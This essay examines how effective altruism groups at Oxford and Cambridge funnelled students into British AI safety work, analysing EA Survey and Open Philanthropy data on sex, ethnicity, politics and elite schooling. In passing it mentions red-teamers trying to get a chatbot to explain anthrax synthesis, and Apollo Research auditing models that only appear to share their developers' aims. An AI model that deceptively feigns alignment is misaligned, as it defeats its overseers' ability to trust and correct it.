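# Oxbridge, effective altruism and the narrowness of recruitment into British AI safety

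## How people reached British AI safety through Oxford, Cambridge and effective altruism

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Britain is one of the main centres of this work. From about 2010, many people entered the field there after encountering effective altruism as students at Oxford or Cambridge (together, Oxbridge). The movement began largely at Oxford, and its student groups, career advisers and funders helped these students towards jobs in AI safety. People inside and outside the field disagree over whether recruitment was too narrow and, if it was, whether the work suffered.

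### The work and the employers

Some of the workforce does technical research on AI models, much of it on alignment. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the British government defines alignment research as steering advanced systems to act as intended, without unintentional or harmful behaviours. Other technical staff test finished models. For example, they try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, then tell the company that built it what worked. Governance researchers study the laws, standards and institutions that could keep the technology under control, and some people do technical or governance work inside government.

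The main employers are Google DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the government's science department that opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Smaller ones include the Centre for the Governance of AI, which started at Oxford, and Apollo Research. According to the UK Government's *AI Futures Grants Partners*, Apollo specialises in auditing models for dangerous failures, especially models that only appear to share their developers' aims.

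### Effective altruism, longtermism and the way to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to the most effective charities. Early members gave to things like malaria nets and deworming, where donors could compare what each pound bought. MacAskill then helped to found 80,000 Hours, named after the rough length of a working life, to advise people on how to do the most good with their careers.

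Effective altruists moved from malaria nets to AI because they rank problems by how much is at stake, how much extra effort would help and how few people are already working on them. In the early 2010s, hardly anyone was working on the chance that an AI system more capable than its makers might escape their control. To people who thought that chance was real, one more researcher seemed likely to do a lot of good.

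Longtermism made work on AI safety look even more valuable. It is the view that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a leading moral priority. Suppose that a piece of work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, it saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. Counting a trillion people who might live later adds another million. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, which is where many objections to this style of reasoning begin. But a person can worry about AI without being a longtermist. Saving 8,000 lives is reason enough to choose a career, and someone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades need not consider distant generations.

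Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, call EA, longtermism and the study of existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe) foundational to AI safety.

### One recruit, step by step

The EA route into AI safety runs through EA student groups, career advice, conferences, grants and institutes with EA links. A composite example is a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge who follows this route to the end. She is rather like the imagined American undergraduate with whom Ahmed and colleagues open their paper. That undergraduate joins a student organisation, reads the book *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a technology company.

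She has passed the toughest selection, admission to Cambridge, before she hears of EA. A student with the same ability at a university without an active group may never receive the invitation. Policy partly determines where the active groups are. EAs call paid or voluntary work to recruit and support new members, above all at universities, "community building", and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has concentrated that work on a small number of universities. Around 2021 it gave extra support to about 19 "focus universities", including Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics. A later pilot covered ten, and Oxford and Cambridge are the only British universities on the list that Joris P posted for CEA's groups team.

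A student finds the effective altruism group's stall at a freshers' fair and applies for its "fellowship", a reading group with no stipend. The one that EA Cambridge advertises is free and lasts six weeks. Three to seven people meet a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after two or three hours of preparation. Week one is about helping as many people as possible with limited time. Week two is about how much more effective some interventions are than others, with global poverty as the example. Week three covers animals and expected value, week four longtermism and forecasting, and week five AI. A student who signed up because of global poverty therefore spends a month on the premises that make AI look important before reaching AI itself. Organisers invite doubts and counterarguments in the last week, but some of the students who disagree may have left by then.

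Some groups choose among applicants at this point, and there is reason to doubt that they choose well. McCurdy and Woodside, who helped to run the EA group at Yale, compared the scores they had given applicants with how engaged those people later became, and found no correlation. They tentatively advised other groups with enough capacity to stop being selective. The comparison presumably covered only students the group had admitted, so it cannot show how engaged the rejected applicants would have become.

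Far more people leave of their own accord. Applications for the introductory course in the ten-university pilot averaged 32 per group in one autumn term, up from 14 a year before. CEA's target for 2027 was eight or more "highly engaged" graduates a year from each university, so even a group that hit the target would lose most of its applicants. Sceptics stop coming without being turned away, because they get busy or find the conversation strange.

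A student who wants to continue after an introductory course has several options. EA Cambridge's *In Depth Fellowship* takes people who already know the introductory material. Students can also skip the EA course and start with a group devoted to AI alone. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) runs the two-stage *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, in which only participants who complete the introductory assignments satisfactorily may go on to the in-depth workshops. Professionals and academics may apply as well as students, but the workshops take place in person in Cambridge, and the organisers expect nearly all applicants to live there or in London. In early 2025, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) ran a six-week fellowship for selected applicants in groups of five to eight, with a second acceptance decision halfway through, before fellows split into technical and governance tracks. Fellows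 did all the reading during the sessions, which must have helped anyone with a part-time job.

**Career advice.** By now she has read the 80,000 Hours website, which is open to anyone, and she applies for a one-to-one call with an adviser. Not everyone gets a call. CEA once offered its own campus staff guaranteed access to them as a perk, which suggests that others could not count on a place. The adviser can point her to openings and introduce her to people who work in the field.

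EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, admits people by application. A student who attends spends much of the weekend in short meetings with researchers and employers. It may cost her nothing, as the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has described conferences with free tickets and travel as an ordinary part of what a university group can offer. Similar contact was available year-round in Oxford, where CEA shared offices with two research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute (since closed) and the Global Priorities Institute. CEA offered to fly its campus organisers in to work from these offices, so a student organiser could spend a week among researchers whose papers her reading group had discussed.

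**A grant or research fellowship.** The earlier stages mostly select for people who are nearby and stay interested, but this one is competitive. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now close to Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Much of the money comes from a few donors with EA ties. The largest, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. Another donor, the FTX Future Fund, closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in 2022. Applicants these funders reject have few others to try, and those without savings may have to take a different job.

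Employers interview and test candidates, but it helps if someone there already knows the candidate. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently hired for a small team, told Transformer that taking on someone he knows is much easier than vetting a stranger from scratch. His team is not a British institute, but the incentive would be the same anywhere a small field is concentrated in a few offices. Transformer names London and the San Francisco Bay Area as the two places where AI safety is concentrated in this way.

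Many people in British AI safety never took these steps. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, describes an AISI staff of about 100 who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and who include weapons inspectors and public health researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government for lower pay than companies offer. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so much future hiring will go through a public body that no EA organisation runs. But a person's last employer is weak evidence about whether they took the EA route, because someone who joined from a university or a technology company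 may have attended the kind of reading group described above as an undergraduate.

### Three kinds of narrowness

People who call this workforce narrow can mean different things. Social narrowness concerns class, sex, ethnicity and the kind of school people went to. Educational narrowness concerns which universities they attended and what they studied. Ideological narrowness concerns shared moral and political assumptions, such as the belief that one should compare causes by expected value, or that people who will live in a thousand years count as much as people alive today.

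Any of these can occur without the others. If a safety institute hired only Cambridge mathematicians from poor families, its staff would be about as narrow in education as they could be, but none would come from wealth. An online course could enrol students from forty countries and refer to employers only those who already thought that AI threatens extinction. The people it referred would share that conviction and little else. Former pupils of one expensive school may attend a dozen different universities, study different subjects and share no opinions, political or otherwise.

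Social and ideological narrowness often occur together, and writers often conflate them. Transformer refers to a "small, homogeneous community", but its evidence is about shared funders, friendships, forums and publishing habits, with almost nothing on class or schooling. Forlini, drawing on a 2024 survey of effective altruists, reports that 68.8 per cent were male and 70 per cent leaned left. The first figure is social and the second ideological, and neither is evidence for the other. Ahmed and colleagues define the "epistemic community" they studied by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, so their findings concern ideology and do not by themselves show how many AI safety researchers went to private schools.

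Similarly, a remedy for one kind of narrowness can leave others in place. A bursary can bring in a student from a poorer family without changing what she reads on the course. A new group in Leeds or Belfast would widen the range of universities, but if it used the Cambridge syllabus, its members might well form the same opinions as those in the Cambridge group.

### The three positions

Critics hold that a small set of people, too alike in background and outlook, gained great influence over how Britain and other countries prepare for advanced AI, and that their ideas get too little scrutiny from anyone unlike them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a paper from July 2026, calls this danger an "epistemic monoculture", a phrase it takes from work by Ahmed and colleagues. Defenders answer that a new field with few staff had to recruit where able and ambitious students were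 easiest to find, at the age when they choose careers, and that hiring through acquaintances saved tiny organisations a lot of vetting. A third group has worked to create other ways into the field. BlueDot Impact's *About us* describes how reading groups at Cambridge in 2021 grew into free online courses that more than 10,000 people have taken, and ML4Good runs residential bootcamps with free teaching, board and lodging. People in this group can want future recruits to come from elsewhere and still think Oxbridge was a sensible place to begin.

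## What the surveys show about who came in

Critics, defenders and reformers mostly argue from the same few figures, nearly all of which describe effective altruists worldwide. None is a headcount of British AI safety workers, so any claim about the make-up of that workforce is partly inference.

### The EA Surveys

The biggest source is the EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire that researchers close to the movement have run in most years since 2014. In 2019, Rethink Charity received 2,987 responses and kept the 2,513 from people who accepted the basic ideas of EA and could loosely be described as effective altruists. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* is based on 3,567 responses, and the 2024 survey received 2,078.

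| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,513 | 3,567 | 2,078 |
| Men | 70.9% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| White | 86.9% | 76.3% | 75% |
| Left or centre-left | 72% | 76.6% | 70% |
| Right or centre-right | about 3% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The white share fell by less than it appears to in the table. In 2019 people could tick several ethnic categories, so someone of mixed background could count as white. For the 2024 results, the analysts recalculated the white share as 80.5 per cent in 2019 and 78 per cent in 2022.

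Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, because there is no list of effective altruists to sample from. The 2019 sample leaned towards people who followed EA media, and the analysts suspect that less committed people tend not to reply. Responses also fell by 42 per cent between 2022 and 2024, so a change of two or three percentage points between those years may mean very little.

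Most respondents do not work on AI safety, either. In 2024, 28.7 per cent said their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important cause, and 26.5 per cent said it was donating money. Research was the most popular career strategy, at 18.5 per cent, and men chose it more often than women did (20.2 against 14 per cent). This weakly suggests that AI safety research is even more male than the movement, but "research" here includes subjects as different as malaria and moral philosophy.

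People who joined EA more recently are less likely to be men. This could mean that EA now recruits more women, or that women leave sooner and so are scarcer among long-standing members. Sleegers and Moss followed each year's joiners through successive surveys and found no significant difference between men's and women's dropout rates. So recruitment has probably changed, but not enough to shift the overall share of men much since 2018.

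The lean is much stronger in politics. In 2024, 70 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right, while 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian. Young graduates are to the left of older voters in most of the countries concerned, so it would be unfair to compare respondents with the whole electorate, but the share on the right is still very low. Moral and religious views were also similar. Among Rethink Charity's respondents in 2019, 80.7 per cent identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, and about 86 per cent were atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious.

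One reader of the 2024 results suggested that left-wingers had quit after the movement's scandals. The analysts tested this by tracing individuals from one survey to the next. About 77 per cent of those on the left in 2022 could not be found in the 2024 data, similar to the figure for centrists (74 per cent). Of the left-wingers they could trace, 27 per cent had moved to the centre-left. The share who could not be found was highest among people on the right or centre-right, at about 85 per cent, but there were only 79 of them. People who used a new email address could not be traced either, so this is at most a hint that conservatives leave faster.

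### Counting Oxford and Cambridge

Respondents in 2024 named Oxford most often (4.7 per cent), followed by Cambridge (3.5 per cent) and Harvard (2.4 per cent). It is unclear whether these are percentages of people or of mentions, because respondents could list up to five universities. The 1,652 people who listed any gave an average of 1.57 each, or about 2,590 mentions in total. About 122 people had studied at Oxford, or 7.4 per cent of those who named a university, if the 4.7 per cent is a share of mentions, but only about 78 if it is a share of people.

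About 8 per cent of the 2024 respondents had attended Oxford or Cambridge on one reading, and about 13 per cent on the other, though both figures count anyone who attended both universities twice. The 2019 survey gives a slight reason to prefer the higher figure. That year, Oxford and Cambridge made up 7.7 per cent of the 1,556 valid answers about first degrees. The 2024 question also covered postgraduate study, which should raise the share, but fewer of the 2024 respondents lived in Britain, which would lower it.

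The 2019 figure is the better one to use because it covers first degrees, which are the relevant ones for an argument about undergraduate recruitment. Few people take two first degrees, so the number of mentions should also be close to the number of people.

World rankings are a poor way to follow the trend. According to Sleegers and Moss, 18.4 per cent of respondents in 2022 had attended a top-25 university, and almost 30 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure leaves out people who named no university, and including them lowers it to about 24 per cent. The 2022 breakdown is also a problem, because 38 per cent had attended a top-100 university and 61.3 per cent one outside the top 250, which leaves less than 1 per cent for the 150 universities in between. Presumably the 61.3 per cent includes people whose university was unranked or who named no university.

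By any of these counts, most effective altruists did not go to Oxford or Cambridge. The movement is also less centred on undergraduates than its reputation suggests. In the 2024 survey, the median age at first involvement was 24, and only 9.4 per cent of respondents were undergraduates.

### The people a funder thought promising

A second survey covers a group much closer to the subject. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, mostly invited people whom he, his colleague or their advisers knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good in their careers, and he did not advertise it. He called these judgements very rough and expected that he had missed many people who deserved an invitation.

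Of this group, 61 per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, on a list that Open Philanthropy made by averaging two published rankings. The 2019 EA Survey's figure of about 15 per cent covers first degrees only, and the comparable figure for this group is 44 per cent. An elite first degree was therefore about three times as common among the people the funder had picked out.

Oxford and Cambridge each supplied 8 per cent of the group's undergraduates. (Open Philanthropy's wording could mean 8 per cent between them, but its comparison with the much smaller MIT only makes sense if each supplied 8.) Together they supplied about 16 per cent, or some 35 people, roughly double the Oxbridge share in the 2019 EA Survey. The share from the top 15 as a whole tripled, so most of the extra concentration came from other universities on the list. Most of the people in the 61 per cent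 went to neither Oxford nor Cambridge, so that figure is a poor measure of Oxbridge dominance.

Open Philanthropy's group was also more likely to have a doctorate or be working towards one, at 39 per cent against 16 per cent in the 2019 EA Survey. Its members had first heard of EA or related ideas at an average age of 20. A similar share of both groups had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, with 68 per cent in Open Philanthropy's and between 60 and 70 per cent in the larger EA Survey.

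So the people whom a major funder considered promising had been to far more prestigious universities than effective altruists in general. The survey doesn't show why. Students at those universities may have been more able or cared more about the work, or they may have been no better but got further because they had active groups, nearby researchers and introductions. The gap may also partly come from how Rose drew up the list. If two young researchers were equally good, but one shared a building in Oxford with an adviser to Open Philanthropy and the other worked alone in Leeds, only the first would be likely to get an invitation. Open Philanthropy attributed some of Oxford's popularity for graduate study among the respondents to two research institutes there, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute.

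Rose also warned that the data mainly cover success stories. Someone who tried a reading group, disliked it and went into another field would not be among the 217. Because he favoured people who had entered the field fairly recently but were already well known to the advisers, most of the influences that respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018. The data include nobody who entered after the chatbot boom.

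### How many British respondents went to Oxbridge?

Both surveys are international, so they understate Oxbridge's importance in Britain. In 2019, 16 per cent of respondents to the EA Survey lived in the UK. By 2024 the share was 13.5 per cent (Elsey and Moss, *EA Survey 2024*).

The published results do not list universities separately for British respondents, but they do set an upper limit on the Oxbridge share. Of every 1,000 respondents in 2019, about 160 lived in the UK and about 77 had a first degree from Oxford or Cambridge. If all 77 lived in the UK, they would make up 48 per cent of the British respondents. The real share must be lower, because some Oxbridge graduates live abroad. It would be 36 per cent if three-quarters of the 77 lived in the UK, and 24 per cent if half did.

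This assumes that people who named their first university were as likely to live in the UK as people who did not, and that almost nobody named both Oxford and Cambridge. It also treats "British" as meaning "living in Britain", which is a large simplification. Elsey and Moss found that 34.1 per cent of UK respondents in 2024 were originally from another country. If the share was the same in 2019, only about 105 of the 160 were from the UK, and the ceiling for that group rises to 73 per cent.

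There is no equally firm lower limit on the Oxbridge share, but Oxbridge graduates were heavily over-represented among British effective altruists who answered the survey. Less than 1 per cent of the British population went to Oxford or Cambridge. For the British respondents to match that, at least 76 of the 77 Oxbridge graduates in the survey would have had to live abroad. A fairer comparison is with graduates, who make up about 40 per cent of working-age adults, so Oxbridge accounts for at most 2.5 per cent of them. Even to match that share, about 73 of the 77 would have had to live abroad. A reasonable guess is that between a quarter and two-fifths of the British respondents went to Oxford or Cambridge.

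The same calculation is much less reliable for Open Philanthropy's 217, because the UK share of that group is unknown. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 21 per cent of the most highly engaged respondents came from the UK, which can serve as a rough estimate. If the 217 had the same mix, at most about 76 per cent of the British members were from Oxbridge. If only 16 per cent of the group were British, perhaps because an American funder knew fewer British people, the Oxbridge share could be anything up to 100 per cent.

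Oxford also matters more than its share of respondents implies. In 2024, 72 per cent of the respondents living there put themselves in the top category of engagement with EA, compared with 49 per cent in London. Some of that gap is circular, since people who work for EA organisations in Oxford will naturally call themselves highly engaged. But Elsey and Moss found British respondents more engaged than American ones even with everyone in Oxford excluded. British respondents also gave AI risk a relatively higher priority than Americans did.

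### British baselines

Oxbridge graduates are over-represented in most influential British occupations, so a high share in AI safety would not by itself make the field unusual. *Elitist Britain 2025* (Holt-White, Latham and colleagues, 2025), a study for the social mobility charity the Sutton Trust, looked at where people in the country's most powerful and prestigious jobs went to school and university. Some of the groups it covered resemble employers in AI safety.

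| Group | Private school | Oxford or Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| UK population | 7% | under 1% |
| All leading people in the study | 36% | 21% |
| Permanent secretaries (heads of government departments) | 47% | 66% |
| Senior think-tank staff | 25% | 37% |
| Chief executives of fast-growing technology firms | 26% | 17% |

If between a quarter and two-fifths of British effective altruists went to Oxbridge, the share is about the same as among the people who run think tanks, and much lower than among the people who run Whitehall. The comparison is slightly unfair to think tanks and Whitehall because it compares people at the top of long careers with a movement whose members are mostly in their twenties and thirties and have had less time to be filtered by promotion.

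Private-school percentages can also mislead when a group includes many people schooled abroad. Among the technology executives, the private-school share is 26 per cent overall but 45 per cent among those who went to school in the UK, because 42 per cent of the group went to school abroad. An organisation that hires widely from other countries can lower its percentage without hiring any more people from British comprehensives. A third of British EA respondents are originally from elsewhere, so any staff survey in AI safety would need to report the UK-schooled separately.

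Oxford and Cambridge are less exclusive than they were. In the early 1960s, Holt-White and colleagues note, 34 per cent of Oxford's students and 27 per cent of Cambridge's came from state secondary schools. In the 2025 intake the figures were 66.5 and 72.5 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *Oxbridge state school intake creeps up after years of declines* (2026). Private schools teach about 6 per cent of all pupils but 12 per cent of those taking A-levels, which is the fairer comparison for university entry. Private pupils' share of places at Oxford is still nearly three times their share of A-level students.

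Other measures of disadvantage have barely improved. Students from some of the country's most deprived areas made up 20.9 per cent of the UK students Oxford accepted and 20.5 per cent of those Cambridge accepted, both slightly lower than in 2021. At Oxford, 6.6 per cent had once been eligible for free school meals, down from 8.1 per cent the year before but up from 5.3 per cent in 2021. Black and minority ethnic students made up 30 per cent of Oxford's undergraduates, up from 24.6 per cent in 2021.

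These figures help to show which imbalances in EA could come from Oxbridge admissions and which could not. If EA groups had recruited evenly from recent Oxbridge students, around three in ten of their British members would have come from private schools, four times the national rate. But women made up 50.6 per cent of Oxford's entrants in 2025 and were also the majority in 2021. Only 26.3 per cent of EA respondents in 2024 were women. Oxbridge admissions cannot account for that gap, though the subjects that attract people to EA and the groups themselves may each account for some of it.

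### Class and the missing staff figures

School type is only a rough guide to class. It works fairly well for private schools. Holt-White and colleagues cite a study in which 74 per cent of private schools' Year 11 pupils came from the richest quarter of households, and full means-tested bursaries cover 1 per cent of places. State schools are far more mixed. Grammar schools are disproportionately middle class, and the best-performing comprehensives also take more advantaged pupils than average, so a state-educated Cambridge mathematician may still come from a well-off professional family.

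The Sutton Trust recommends asking what a person's parents did for a living when that person was 14. The demographic results of the 2019, 2022 and 2024 EA Surveys include neither parental occupation nor the type of school respondents attended. The 2020 questionnaire included a question on financial or job insecurity in childhood, and relatively few respondents reported any. One of the analysts has since said that he would recommend a different measure of class. He added that effective altruists seem to come from strikingly well-off backgrounds, which is only an impression, though he is well placed to judge.

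There is even less evidence about the staff of British AI safety organisations. The Indian Express reports where AISI's employees worked before, but not their schools, universities, sex or parents' occupations. The one team leader whose education it mentions, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who went to Harvard. A count of Oxbridge graduates would exclude him, though most critics of elite recruitment would still consider him an example of it.

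The EA Surveys and Open Philanthropy's survey did not sample people by employer, so they cannot show what proportion of researchers at AISI, Google DeepMind or Apollo Research went to Oxbridge, how many came through EA, or whether those who came through EA had richer parents than their colleagues.

Holt-White and colleagues want the government to make every employer with more than 250 staff report its staff's class backgrounds. That would not help much here. AISI, with about 100 people, is too small to qualify, and its figures would be combined with the rest of its parent department's. Most of the charities are even smaller. At an institute with 15 researchers, a published table of parental occupations would come close to identifying them, so useful figures would probably have to come from a survey that pooled many organisations.

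## The case that recruitment was socially and educationally exclusive

Critics of the EA route say that every stage of recruitment favoured people who already had money, a good school or the right friends, which made a narrow workforce likely. They can make much of this argument without a staff census. Most of these critics write about effective altruism worldwide. The British evidence is thinner, and the best of it comes from a summer school in Oxford.

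### The critics and their targets

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, called effective altruism "an overwhelmingly white male group based largely out of Oxford University and Silicon valley" in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (WIRED, 2022). She objects mainly to the group's power. She thinks it now drives the research agenda in AI and has set off a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. The surveys support "white" and "male". Only a small minority of respondents live in Britain, so "based largely" in those two places is a fairer description of the movement's institutions at the time than of its members.

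In *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in January 2023, Linsey McGoey blames effective altruism on arrogance and naivety at elite universities across the English-speaking world. Her essay opens with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a racist email that Nick Bostrom, a professor there, sent to a mailing list in 1996. Bostrom wrote the email years before the institute existed and has since apologised, so it is weak evidence about whom the institute hired.

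McGoey has a better argument about class. She calls effective altruism a fundamentally conservative movement because it presents billionaires as a solution to global poverty, when she thinks they are a cause of it. If she is right, a student who regards great fortunes as part of the problem has a reason to stay away that free conference tickets would not remove.

Some of the harshest critics of effective altruism belong to the movement. Early in 2023, soon after FTX collapsed, an anonymous group of effective altruists described the typical member as a white man in his twenties or thirties from an upper-middle-class Western family, who studied philosophy, mathematics, computing or economics at an elite American or British university. Several of the group admitted that they fitted this description. They wanted funders to judge university groups more on their proposals and less on the university's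 prestige, and organisers to stop inviting the same kinds of people to networking events.

The anonymous critics' description is accurate about sex, ethnicity and age. The surveys contain almost no data that could test "upper-middle-class", and "elite university" fits the people Open Philanthropy thought promising much better than it fits most members. Perhaps the critics were describing the people they saw at conferences and in offices, who are also the most likely to get jobs.

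Other members had argued in 2022 that a movement of outsiders misjudges the people it wants to help. One of their examples was New Zealand's Covid vaccination campaign. By October 2021, 49 per cent of Māori had received two doses, compared with 72 per cent of everyone eligible. Māori health providers, who by then had more money and more say, raised the number of Māori they had vaccinated by 54.7 per cent in about two months, twice the national increase. Some of that difference arose because a group that starts lower has more room to rise, but the example illustrates that local people knew why their neighbours were not coming forward. It is hard to apply to AI safety, because these critics limited their claim about worse solutions to causes other than the long-term future, and a typical alignment researcher is not designing a service for a community she has never met.

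### Where recruiters looked

The simplest part of the criticism is about outreach. CEA concentrated its help on its focus universities, and students at the British ones are more likely than other students to have attended private or selective schools.

In *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, another effective altruist objects to the same policy as inefficient. The writer's example is the Atlas Fellowship, which offered school pupils scholarships of $50,000 when the money could have reached a larger and less elite group. The writer accepts that a movement may want very clever recruits, but asks why it would take the top 0.1 per cent when it could take the top 1 per cent and have ten times as many people to choose from.

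The usual reply, that Oxbridge is narrow because British schooling is unequal, is correct and excuses the student organisers from most of the blame. A student group at Cambridge can recruit only people whom Cambridge has admitted, and it had no control over how many of them came from private schools. The funders are harder to excuse, because they could see who went to Cambridge when they chose to start recruiting there, and that choice made its admissions process their first filter.

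Defenders also point out that giving some universities extra help does not exclude everyone else. A student in Chile founded an EA group with funding and support from one of CEA's programmes, and CEA later hired the student to work on university groups. This is only one case, but it shows that CEA could notice ability outside the places where it spent most.

### Leaf: a summer school for sixth-formers

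Leaf is a nonprofit that encourages academically strong teenagers to think about how they can do the most good. Effective altruism's own website lists Leaf's courses under "Building effective altruism" (*Leaf Summer 2026*). In 2022 Leaf brought sixth-formers to Lady Margaret Hall, an Oxford college, for ten days. One of them later went to St John's College, Oxford, and wrote about the experience in *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me*, published in the student newspaper Cherwell.

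By this account, Leaf spent over £2,000 on each participant, including accommodation, restaurant dinners, bowling and escape rooms. The teenagers attended sessions on ranking the world's problems, finding neglected kinds of suffering and planning careers. They compared the importance of farm animal suffering and bioweapons, and considered whether hostile AI was the greatest threat. The writer, then seventeen, attended a conference in Berlin partly funded by cryptocurrency money barely a month after first hearing of effective altruism.

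The writer is sure that Leaf expected most of the group to go to Oxbridge and saw this as useful, because the participants were future decision-makers and one great success would repay the cost of everyone's dinners. The writer found on arrival that several participants already knew each other because they came from the same group of ambitious grammar schools. Grammar schools are state schools that select pupils by an exam at about age 11. The article gives no count and does not describe a gathering of private-school pupils. It is better evidence of educational narrowness than of wealth.

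A working-class participant told Cherwell that the Leaf summer school was their first experience of "the Oxbridge style of learning", and that its debates about how to do good still influenced their career plans. An expensive education might have given them that experience earlier. Another former participant left thinking that the EA approach was too numerical and not empathetic enough.

Leaf's director, Jamie Harris, replied that the programme often reminded him how much young people could do to help others. He mentioned alumni who were studying how to improve government decisions or raising money for people in poverty. These examples partly answer the writer's larger worry, that many participants had treated Leaf as a step towards essay prizes, free travel and an ordinary lucrative career, but they do not show which schools the participants came from.

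In *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf* (2023), Harris reported that 36 per cent of Leaf's 2022 group had achieved the top grade, a 9, in every GCSE, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. He put the national figure at 0.6 per cent. He also reported that 66 per cent gave an ethnicity other than white, against 24 per cent in the EA community, and that 46 per cent were female. The group was therefore far more mixed than the EA movement in sex and ethnicity, but very narrow in exam results. Harris did not report parents' occupations, types of school or eligibility for free school meals, the figures that would settle the argument about class.

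Leaf found applicants by emailing schools, which could have helped or disadvantaged poorer pupils. In *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, Harris recalls that his predecessors emailed about 200 schools in 2021, received about 70 applications and accepted 16 people. He used the same method in 2022 and received 174 applications. An unsolicited email can reach a school where nobody has heard of effective altruism, which is fairer than relying on friends of friends. But a teacher has to pass it on, and a sixth form that employs someone to manage Oxbridge applications is probably more likely to do so.

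Leaf's 2023 summer school covered teaching, travel, food and a room, according to *Leaf Changemakers Fellowship*, so fees were not the obstacle in those years. That notice appeared on the site of Next Steps South West, a regional service that encourages young people into higher education, which shows that Leaf did advertise to pupils outside the most ambitious schools. But Leaf asked for a high proportion of GCSEs at grades 8 and 9, which richer children are much more likely to have. Free places did not help pupils who missed those grades but might have achieved them at a better school.

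Harris gave up the residential programme after 2023. Three months after that year's course, he and a colleague had compared the people they accepted with those they narrowly rejected, and found too little effect to justify the expense. He switched to online courses, which cost about £250 for each person who completed one at the highest level.

Leaf now charges those who can pay. Most families pay about $200, according to *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students*. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of students took free places. Leaf gives a free place to everyone who asks, so this figure measures how many asked, not how many were poor. The students also came from more than 30 countries, so the figure is a weak guide to Britain.

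Leaf now selects with puzzle tests and questions about doing good. The people it admitted in winter 2026 scored on average at the 91st percentile for adults. Puzzle tests may disadvantage able pupils at weak schools less than GCSEs do, although practice helps with puzzles too. Leaf still has links with elite universities. A flyer for Leaf (2026) on the website of a grammar school in Poole advertises seminars with "Oxbridge and Ivy student mentors". Leaf has also merged its operations with Non-Trivial, a research programme for teenagers. More than half of the two programmes' alumni who reported a university were at an Ivy League or global top-ten one, according to *Help us find and support the world's most talented* (2026).

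The Leaf summer school can have had little effect on who works in British AI safety today, because a participant who was 17 in 2022 was about 21 in 2026, and few will have had time to become researchers. It matters to the argument because it shows that EA donors, who supplied most of Leaf's money, were willing to spend £2,000 on a teenager whom Oxford was likely to admit anyway.

### Who can afford to wait

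Critics also point to money. *Doing good is a privilege* argues that the movement ends up hiring the privileged because most people in the world depend on their wages and cannot compete with those who can work for little or nothing. EA jobs are hard to get, and many organisations accept unpaid volunteers, so people who can volunteer gain experience that others lack. Some organisations also pay low wages or set unpaid trial tasks.

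One premise is shaky, because the critic of the Atlas Fellowship, who is just as worried about elitism, complains that EA organisations often pay more than the market rate. The two accounts may describe different employers or different years. They could also both be right about the same career, if a well-paid job comes after a long stretch of volunteering, trial tasks and short grants. In that case, the high salary doesn't help people who run out of money before they get the job.

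A funder can treat two researchers identically and still keep only the one whose parents live in London. Suppose, using invented figures, that two graduates each win a six-month research grant and then wait three months to hear whether the funder will renew it. If living in London costs £1,800 a month, each needs £5,400 to get through the wait. One moves back in with her parents. The other takes a job in insurance, and when the funder says yes she has a notice period to work and doesn't come back.

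Some effective altruists have listed the financial security of elite graduates as a benefit of recruiting them. They reason that EA careers are less stable than medicine or teaching, so people with something to fall back on can commit more easily. This is quite plausible as a prediction about who will stay, but those who make the argument concede most of what the critics allege, because a recruiter who acts on it is choosing people for their savings, which have no bearing on how well they would test a model for dangerous failures.

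Others in the movement reply that grants have the opposite effect, because they let people without private means leave a job and try a project. A grant also means that somebody has examined the plan, whereas a rich person can fund their own bad idea for years. This is a good argument against the view that the field would be fairer without grants, but a weaker defence of short grants. Funders could meet much of the criticism by paying for longer periods, deciding sooner and covering the gap between awards.

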